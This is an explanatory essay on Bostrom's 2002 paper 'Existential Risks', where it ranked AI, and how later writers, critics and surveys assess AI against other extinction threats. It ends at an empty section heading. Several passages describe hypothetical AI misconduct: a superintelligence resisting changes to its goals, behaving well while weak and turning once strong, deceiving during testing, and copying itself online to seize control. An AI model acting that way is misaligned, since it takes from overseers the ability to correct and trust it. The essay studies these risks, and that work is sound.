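# Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" and its ranking of AI, compared with later thinking and events

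## What the 2002 paper said and where it placed AI

An existential risk is something that could kill everyone, or permanently cut the survivors off from most of what their descendants might have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named and defined the concept in *Existential Risks*. He listed 23 ways such a disaster could happen, including four catch-all entries for things nobody had thought of. He sorted them into four categories and ranked them within each by rough probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth in the first category, which covered sudden extinction, behind nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. In this literature, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

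Many later writers on existential risk put AI first. How much they disagree with the 2002 paper, if at all, depends on what Bostrom meant by placing AI fourth.

### Origins

The paper began as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. The institute's main interest was molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build machines atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom called the written text a "beefed-up" version of the talk, said it paid particular attention to destructive nanotechnology, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. This background helps explain why nanotechnology gets the longest treatment of any threat in the paper, though it doesn't show that he tailored the ranking to his audience.

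AI was nevertheless prominent from the start. When Bostrom announced the first version on a mailing list on 12 May 2001, the abstract named only two technologies, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The published abstract kept both and added nuclear holocaust as a well-known threat.

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the paper came out in March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, he had founded that journal with David Pearce in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and was its first editor-in-chief. Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to outgrow present human limits, and the paper's vocabulary reflects that hope. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of highly enhanced beings that we might become, with much longer lives and much greater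 mental and physical powers, and he counts never reaching it as a disaster in itself.

### The definition

Bostrom started with a grid that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Among personal risks, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. Among local risks, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom marked the remaining cell, for risks that are both global and terminal, with an X and called these existential risks.

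"Terminal" covers not only death but also cases where victims survive and are permanently crippled, as with a life sentence or permanent enslavement. The formal definition therefore includes both, calling a risk existential if its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom set a high bar for existential risk. He classed a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He classed a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan the same way, though it might be terminal for the cities hit.

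The second half of the definition depends on the word "potential", whose meaning is contested. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, pointed out that there is no objective fact about what it means. A transhumanist measures potential by enhancement and growth, whereas an anarcho-primitivist might think that humanity reaches its full potential by returning to hunting and gathering.

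Bostrom used "probability" to mean the best subjective estimate available at the time, and his example was the first atomic bomb test. Some of those involved had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counted it as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule it out. So a threat on the 2002 list that has come to nothing may still have deserved its place, given what people knew when he wrote.

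### The four categories

Bostrom borrowed the tone of his labels from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper rather than a bang.

- **Bangs**: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunches**: human life goes on, but it never reaches a posthuman stage.
- **Shrieks**: a posthuman stage arrives, but it realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
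- **Whimpers**: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

The bangs are the longest list and the one people usually have in mind when they cite the ranking.

| Rank | Bang | How it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-copying microscopic machines that eat or poison the biosphere, or rival powers fight a war with them |
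| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | All-out war, perhaps with a nuclear winter and the collapse of civilisation |
| 3 | Simulation shutdown | Our world is a computer simulation and its operators end it |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers give it goals that lead it to wipe us out |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | A tyrant, a terrorist or a careless laboratory creates a doomsday virus |
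| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | Self-copying machines escape control |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Catch-all |
| 8 | Physics disasters | A particle accelerator sets off the decay of empty space, or makes a black hole that swallows the planet |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A pandemic spreads through a crowded, well-travelled world |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body more than 1 km across, and probably 3 to 10 km, hits Earth |
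| 11 | Runaway global warming | Warming feeds on itself, as may have happened on Venus |

Bostrom ordered the threats by how likely each is to cause extinction, which can differ greatly from how likely it is to happen at all. He ranked nuclear war second, though he said he doubted it would kill everyone, reasoning that we cannot be sure it wouldn't.

Bostrom argued at some length for ranking the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. A destructive nanobot seemed easier to build than a worldwide defence against one, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability. Regulation would be hard because the technology needs no rare isotopes or large, visible factories. Two roughly equal powers armed with it would each have strong reasons to build up their arsenals and to strike first. He ranked accidental misuse five places lower because engineers have many ways to prevent it, such as making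 the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.

The third-ranked risk, that we live in a simulation that gets shut down, rests on a philosophical argument. If future civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours may be simulated, and a simulation can stop at any moment. Bostrom conceded that some readers would find it frivolous to list this next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody refuted the argument.

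Bostrom wrote that he had tried to rank the bangs "roughly", and he offered the result more as "a basis for further discussion" than as a set of firm claims. He attached no number to any entry.

The other lists are shorter. The crunches, in order, are resource depletion or ecological destruction, a misguided world government or another static social order that halts progress, "dysgenic" pressures (a slow decline in inherited intellectual ability, which Bostrom expected other developments to overtake), and technological arrest. The shrieks are takeover by an upload, flawed superintelligence, and a repressive global regime. The whimpers are the erosion of our values by evolution and destruction by an alien civilisation. Each of these three lists ends with an entry for something unforeseen.

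Bostrom compared the categories only loosely. Crunches as a group seemed to him much less likely than bangs. He gave shrieks "substantial probability" but never said whether a shriek was more or less likely than a bang.

### Where AI appears

The entry on AI among the bangs consists of three sentences and a reference to an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Bostrom writes that we might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate us, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". In his example, somebody asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

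He described the error as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. People want a mathematical problem solved as one small goal among many, but solving it is the machine's only goal. More computing power makes a solution more likely, and matter can be turned into computing power, so the machine's goal gives it no reason to spare the matter that people are made of or live on. A machine with the wrong goal and enough power would be dangerous even without malice or malfunction. Later writers call this misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The example was probably not new. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes the same scenario, with the machine set to prove a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

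The entry on superintelligence gives no argument for ranking it just below simulation shutdown and just above an engineered virus. For nanotechnology, by contrast, Bostrom explains why he thought means of attack would develop faster than defences.

AI then turns up again, several times, outside the bangs:

- The second shriek, "flawed superintelligence", is the same programming mistake with a different ending. The machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and the future that results is a poor fraction of what was possible.
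- In the third shriek, the repressive regime, a small group could control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. Here the machine does exactly what its owners want. The trouble is the owners.
- In a footnote that Bostrom attached to the crunches, he considered a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. The note has the word "whimper" where the context calls for "crunch", apparently a slip. Such a machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity, he added, or else the case would be a shriek.
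- The top-ranked whimper depends on machine minds as competitors.

This whimper could result from very fast evolution. Human evolution is slow because human generations are long, but machine intelligences could copy themselves almost at once. So could uploads, which are human minds transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates it. Some of these beings, whom Bostrom called hobbyists, would spend part of their resources on things that have value but no economic use. Others would spend everything on growth. If the law protected property almost perfectly, the hobbyists' share of total resources would shrink. Without that protection they would die out, and perhaps consciousness with them, since the most competitive activities might not involve any. One remedy is to tilt the competition, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists, but this works only if no rival society opts out. It may therefore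 require a single authority at the top. Bostrom's examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, so AI is a possible cure for this whimper as well as a cause of it.

The first shriek is closely related to the AI risks. A single upload improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and leaves everyone else behind. Bostrom treated this separately from AI because the mind starts out human, but later writers apply the same feedback loop to AI. If this scenario is counted, digital minds appear in all three named shrieks and in the leading whimper.

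Bostrom gave an extremely small probability to one AI scenario common in the mass media, in which a population of robots roughly as clever as humans exterminates us in a conventional war.

### What "fourth" can mean

Because AI appears in more than one list, its rank among the bangs does not determine its overall rank. The example below illustrates this with invented figures; Bostrom published none for individual threats.

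| Threat | As a bang | As a shriek | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly programmed superintelligence | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Nanotechnology | 6% misuse, 1% accident | none | 7% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | none | 5% |
| Simulation shutdown | 4.5% | none | 4.5% |
| Takeover by an upload | none | 4.5% | 4.5% |

"Existential Risks" ranks AI fourth among the bangs, behind nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and simulation shutdown, and second among the shrieks, behind takeover by an uploaded mind. The two AI outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up, which puts AI first overall.

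This result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Raising the nanotechnology accident from 1% to 3% puts nanotechnology first with 9%, and raising deliberate misuse to 15% puts it first by a wide margin. These figures fit Bostrom's orderings equally well, so the paper doesn't show whether he put AI first. "Bostrom ranked AI fourth" is accurate only if "among the causes of sudden extinction" is added.

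### Is a killer superintelligence a bang at all?

AI's fourth place is also odd because Bostrom defines a bang as the extinction of *Earth-originating intelligent life*. A superintelligence built on Earth would fit that description if it counts as life, so if it killed every human being and survived, that would not be a bang. Read literally, Bostrom's criterion for ranking the bangs should put AI much lower on the list. He can hardly have meant that, since the entry on AI speaks of annihilating "humankind".

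Turning the solar system into a calculating machine would still be an existential disaster under the other half of Bostrom's definition, because it would drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. But it seems to belong among the shrieks. Bostrom's footnote to the crunches supports this classification, since he assumed there that a sufficiently capable superintelligence would itself be a form of posthumanity.

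Torres gave a harder case, in which the first upload is a religious extremist who multiplies into a population of superintelligent copies. The copies destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and flourish. Intelligent life from Earth survives and, at least by transhumanist standards, keeps its potential, so by the 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has taken place, even though our whole lineage has died violently. Torres called this the "Problem of Bad Extinction" and suggested tying the definition to the present population, or any future population that we care about.

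Bostrom replaced the four categories in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new scheme is based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. *Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. *Permanent stagnation* means that it survives but never reaches maturity. *Flawed realisation* means that it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably bad, and *subsequent ruination* means that it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them. The four correspond loosely to bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

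Bostrom also revised the definition, according to the post *Are existential risks just about humanity*. It now concerned the loss of potential for "desirable future development", and "humanity" explicitly meant Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species. Under this definition the calculating machine is clearly a catastrophe, since nobody would call its future desirable. But the case counts as flawed realisation if the machine reaches technological maturity after killing us, and as extinction if it breaks down first.

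Torres's flourishing extremists are harder to classify, and the disagreement about them is more about values than wording. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors share the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Even a takeover by machines that feel nothing might not count as one if those machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Someone who thinks the survival of *our* lineage matters in itself will reject this, and the 2013 wording does not settle the dispute.

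When ranking AI against other threats, it makes sense to count the AI outcomes together. Whether an AI outcome is a bang or a shriek depends on how one classifies the machine, and that classification shouldn't affect the threat's overall importance.

### The overall estimate

Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to set the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion, and thought the subject would merit very serious attention even if the probability were only 1%.

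Support for it comes partly from the lists and partly from indirect arguments that don't depend on guesses about particular technologies. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable, and that step might lie ahead of us. Bostrom thought it could equally well lie behind us, in the early evolution of life, and drew little from this argument. Our survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because only survivors are around to consider the question. Under the simulation argument, anyone who believes that we are *not* simulated must accept either that we will almost certainly never reach a posthuman stage or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run many simulations of their ancestors. Films and novels may also distort our sense of what is plausible, since sudden extinction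 with no heroes makes a poor story.

Bostrom didn't show how these considerations combine to give 25%, and he set no end date for the estimate. He discussed nearby in the paper which risks are greatest over "a couple of centuries or less", but he didn't tie the estimate to that period, and it covers all four categories, including whimpers that could take far longer to play out. Comparing it with a forecast for 2100 therefore requires assuming a date. He also didn't divide the estimate among the threats, so it gives no figure for AI.

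## Why later writers put AI first, and what became of the paper's advice

The advice at the end of the 2002 paper covers its two central technologies. Bostrom wanted governments to be ready to use force to stop the spread of nanotechnology, but he wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could protect us from other threats. Many later writers kept his aim of reducing existential risk but came to see superintelligence as the main danger.

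### The advice of 2002

Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he called *maxipok*, was to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction, since a collapse of empty space that began in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment. Every action therefore has the same worst case, and under maximin we should simply enjoy ourselves as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok takes probabilities into account, so a 10% risk of existential disaster is still better than a 20% risk.

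Much of the paper's practical advice was cheap to follow. Bostrom wanted more research on existential risks, complaining that scholars had written more about the dung fly. He also wanted more money for asteroid searches, a public body to oversee risky physics experiments, and better stockpiles and quarantine plans for epidemics.

His case for preemptive action was more drastic. He imagined that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, defences are much harder to build, and other laboratories are close behind because most of the research is public. Someone will eventually release a replicator. Bostrom concluded that responsible countries should restrict the use of assemblers until defences are in place, and monitor compliance. If a country refuses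 to join, they should try persuasion, then pressure, then force. He thought developing the technology without regulation would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions, so it should count as aggression. He ruled out waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because it might kill everyone. Any attack should be no larger than necessary, and the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they hit.

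Bostrom didn't apply this argument to AI, but others later did. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such controls would in one respect be easier to enforce on AI than on nanotechnology, because training the largest models takes big, conspicuous buildings full of specialised chips.

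He doubted that anyone could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, but thought we could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, for instance. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, and argued as follows:

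1. We will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever we do.
2. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can advise us on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology. That shortens the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences.
3. If nanotechnology comes first, we face its full danger, and surviving it leaves us hardly any safer from superintelligence.
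4. So superintelligence should come first.

His main exception concerned uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier. If uploading were a safer route to superintelligence than AI, it might be better to develop nanotechnology first.

The argument depends heavily on the first step, and on an unstated assumption that hurrying would not make superintelligence much more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology carries a 10% risk of extinction and that a well-behaved superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. Our chance of surviving both is then 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if nanotechnology comes first and 90% if superintelligence does. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 25%, the second figure falls to 75%, and nanotechnology should come first.

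Critics also dispute the claim that superintelligence is coming whatever we do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) treats its inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, along with the idea that only they can keep us safe from it. And even if aligned superintelligence would solve most other problems, some may need attention before it arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) single out challenges that arise early and opportunities to act that close early.

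### Why AI moved up

The 2002 entry on AI described a single programming mistake. A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave more general reasons for worry. He argued that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he called the general claim the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is a reply to the hope that a machine clever enough to outwit us would also be wise enough to see that paperclips are pointless. It shows that intelligence is no safeguard against bad goals, but not that such goals are likely.

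Most goals could make a machine dangerous because, whatever it is trying to achieve, it will usually have a better chance if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps its present goal. *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom had already used part of this reasoning in 2003, but as reassurance. He argued that a machine would not choose to change its top goal, because that would make the goal less likely to be achieved, so a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. By the same logic, an unfriendly one would stay unfriendly and resist correction. The 2014 book added that such a machine might cooperate while it was weak and turn against us once it was strong, so good behaviour during testing would be little evidence that it was safe.

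A superintelligence could also invent the other weapons on the 2002 list. Bostrom expected it to quickly develop any technology we can now foresee, including molecular nanotechnology and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* described one possible route to nanotechnology, in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to labs that make them to order, and gets someone to mix the products into a crude first nanomachine.

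The threats on the 2002 list now overlap, which affects their ranking. If an AI creates nanobots and kills everyone with them, AI is the underlying cause even though nanobots are the weapon. How much separate danger nanotechnology poses depends on which technology arrives first, a question Bostrom listed as open in 2002.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that humans control the planet's future because of their mental abilities, and would lose that control to more capable machines unless the machines shared our values or obeyed us. Such a machine could take control without a robot army, by copying itself across the internet, acquiring money and persuading people to work for it. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, it could also plan around our countermeasures.

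Writers also changed their minds about where the bad goal would come from. In Bostrom's early papers, a programmer gave the AI the wrong goal by mistake. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. All their photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. Today's developers adjust a vast number of a large AI model's internal values until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in a goal line by line. Many different goals could produce the same scores.

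*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes the resulting problem. Developers have to choose the right objective for training, and the trained system then has to adopt that objective rather than one that merely coincided with it during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated the second kind of failure. The researchers trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. It had kept its abilities but learned the wrong goal. A game-playing agent is far from a superintelligence, but the experiment shows that even a correctly specified reward doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal.

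In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion. They hold that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-directed and very likely to have the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. To justify that much confidence, they need to show not only orthogonality and instrumental convergence but also that training will nearly always miss the intended goal and that nobody will notice and fix the error in time.

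### The case against putting AI first

Engineered pathogens may be the nearer danger, because making one requires no breakthrough comparable to superintelligence. Bostrom had already warned of this in 2002, citing Australian researchers who accidentally created a form of mousepox with 100% mortality while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. He noted that it also killed half of the vaccinated mice and that the work soon appeared in the open literature. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that once scientists identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic and publish its genome, thousands of people may have the skills to make it.

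The usual reply is that killing a great many people is much easier than killing everyone. To kill everyone, a virus would have to reach isolated groups and overcome natural resistance, and it can't respond deliberately when survivors hide. Someone can therefore expect the next great catastrophe to be biological and still think AI is the larger *existential* risk. AI may also help people make pathogens well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and whether a ranking counts that danger under AI or biotechnology is somewhat arbitrary.

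Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, accepts that AI could cause an existential catastrophe but questions the usual picture of it as a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) she describes an accumulative route, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, a search for one dangerous superintelligence could miss the problem, and work on the ordinary harms of AI is also work on existential risk. Her argument's main difficulty is showing that the collapse would be permanent. Under the 2002 definition even a terrible breakdown is endurable if humanity eventually recovers, and societies have recovered from many. Her argument still shows that AI's existential risk doesn't depend entirely on superintelligence.

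In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field's methods. They argued that its dominant approach relies on transhumanism, utilitarianism and a strong concern for the far future, which most people don't share, and that a small, unrepresentative group makes judgements on everyone's behalf. They also objected to studying hazards one at a time without asking what makes societies vulnerable to them. They questioned the assumption behind differential technological development that we can change the order in which technologies arrive but can't stop them, and they worried about the drastic measures that such reasoning can justify. The 2002 paper's passage on preemptive strikes is a good example of such measures.

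Their criticism is strongest against the crunches and shrieks, which depend on what counts as humanity's potential. It matters less for extinction, which people can object to without being transhumanists. It also gives no reason to rank any other threat above AI. If the methods are poor, we should have less confidence in any ranking, including one that puts AI fourth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will be a new kind of agent that escapes human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people rely on it to do, and expect that reliance to change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think power matters more than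 intelligence, and that institutions can limit an AI's power through monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. They also argue that a machine that took "make paperclips" too literally would fail at many smaller jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one.

Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute this view, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow for a long gap between ability and use. A better reply is that a deceptive machine would do the smaller jobs well. Another is that AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, made a related argument in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He said that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that humans would have little chance of controlling it.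 So the disagreement is partly about whether institutions can restrain such a system before it has much contact with the outside world.

### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it would reduce other existential risks. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives another reason for haste, which is that people alive today are dying. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

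His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine reduces everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises expected lifespan if

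(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If success gave people an average of 60 years instead of 1,400, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread. It is the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is *never* to build superintelligence. It doesn't follow that we should launch today at a risk of 90%, because waiting might make the launch safer. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress to the model. Each year of delay costs the lives of about 2.5% of the people now alive, but it also reduces the risk of failure by some fraction. Waiting pays as long as the added safety outweighs the deaths. In symbols, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

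(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With no safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives 97% again. The table applies it to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
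| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. In the basic model, caring less about distant years or being reluctant to gamble with the years one already has favours a later launch. A better quality of life afterwards favours an earlier one. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after the developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best strategy is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which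 means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

The model's answer depends largely on the values built into it. It counts only people who already exist (a person-affecting view), so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that if future people count equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The 2026 paper also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the simulation hypothesis, the basis for the third-ranked bang in his 2002 paper. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

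The mathematician Olle Häggström found that disclaimer inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first, when AI companies might use it to justify racing. He also objects that the model counts people's welfare but mostly ignores their preferences. Many people care about what happens after their death, and few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Above all, Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble.

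The consent objection does not depend on the model's numbers, because a patient's right to choose risky surgery does not give a surgeon the right to impose it on eight billion people.

 The surgery comparison leaves that difference out.

Another objection is that the model has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent enslavement under whoever controls the machine, although the 2002 definition counted such outcomes as terminal. The model also assumes that superintelligence would soon end ageing and that little else will. The post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* disputes both assumptions, and argues that spending the AI industry's budget on longevity research would increase funding for it at least a hundredfold and probably work sooner. Bostrom accepts part of this point, writing that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if ageing were about to slow dramatically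 without superintelligence.

Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised many readers, but its central idea was already in "Existential Risks". He wrote in 2002 that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. A footnote added that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths a day were part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster, of the kind he called a "shriek". He left open whether the view was correct. In his 2014 book he also said that a person-affecting view favours speed. The 2026 paper works the idea out in detail, using a figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

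Bostrom's emphasis has changed more clearly than his view of the danger. He told the interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* that one aim of *Superintelligence* was to draw attention to AI as a possible existential risk. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called the timing paper a striking evolution from that book's caution. But Häggström, despite his criticism, says Bostrom still thinks premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction. In 2019 Bostrom said that AI threatens human existence more than climate change does, a much-quoted remark that Al-Sibai (2025) repeats in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. The remark does not show that he had moved AI up his list, because he had already ranked runaway warming last among the named bangs in 2002.

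Bostrom favours a short pause at a late stage of AI development, but distrusts most ways of getting one. He warns that a pause could push AI work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, let hardware improve until progress resumes explosively, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra safety work, though he notes that any such lead is now only a few months. In a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which Shortform's *#2525* summarised in July 2026, he again said that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but doubted that competing companies and countries would slow down voluntarily.

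Christiano would pause earlier than Bostrom. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a system in the middle of very rapid progress, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's plan, because a developer that hurries to the point where he would have it pause may then be unable to.

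## What surveys and forecasters have estimated since

Since 2002, several groups have estimated the chance of extinction from many of the threats that Bostrom only ranked. AI comes first or joint first in each comparison, but their highest estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century is more than 25 times the lowest.

### The 2008 Oxford conference

At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

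| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
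| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI is the only threat whose estimate is the same for extinction as for a billion deaths. The estimate for nanotechnology weapons halves, the one for nuclear war falls to a tenth of its value, and the one for natural pandemics to a hundredth. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, which is how AI could tie for first place for extinction while ranking second from last for a million deaths.

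AI had therefore overtaken nuclear war in the ranking by 2008, long before today's AI systems existed. Either people had come to accept the arguments, or the conference attracted people who already did.

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised caution about its results. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. They also warned of "unpacking bias", the tendency to judge a danger more likely when it is split into named parts.

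### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his own odds of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His total was 1 in 6, close to the 19% estimate from 2008 and not far below the 25% that Bostrom had treated as a minimum.

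Ord warned readers not to take his figures as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes him saying they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". If so, they support some parts of his ranking much better than others. He estimates that the risk from AI is a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, but only about three times the risk from engineered pandemics, which is within his margin of error.

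Ord revisited the estimates in a talk in February 2024. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He thought competition between large companies had made AI riskier, government interest had made it safer, and the move from game-playing agents to language models had done some of both. He gave no new numbers, saying that none had moved far. Since he had previously rated nuclear war and climate change equally, nuclear war now ranks higher.

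### The 2022 tournament

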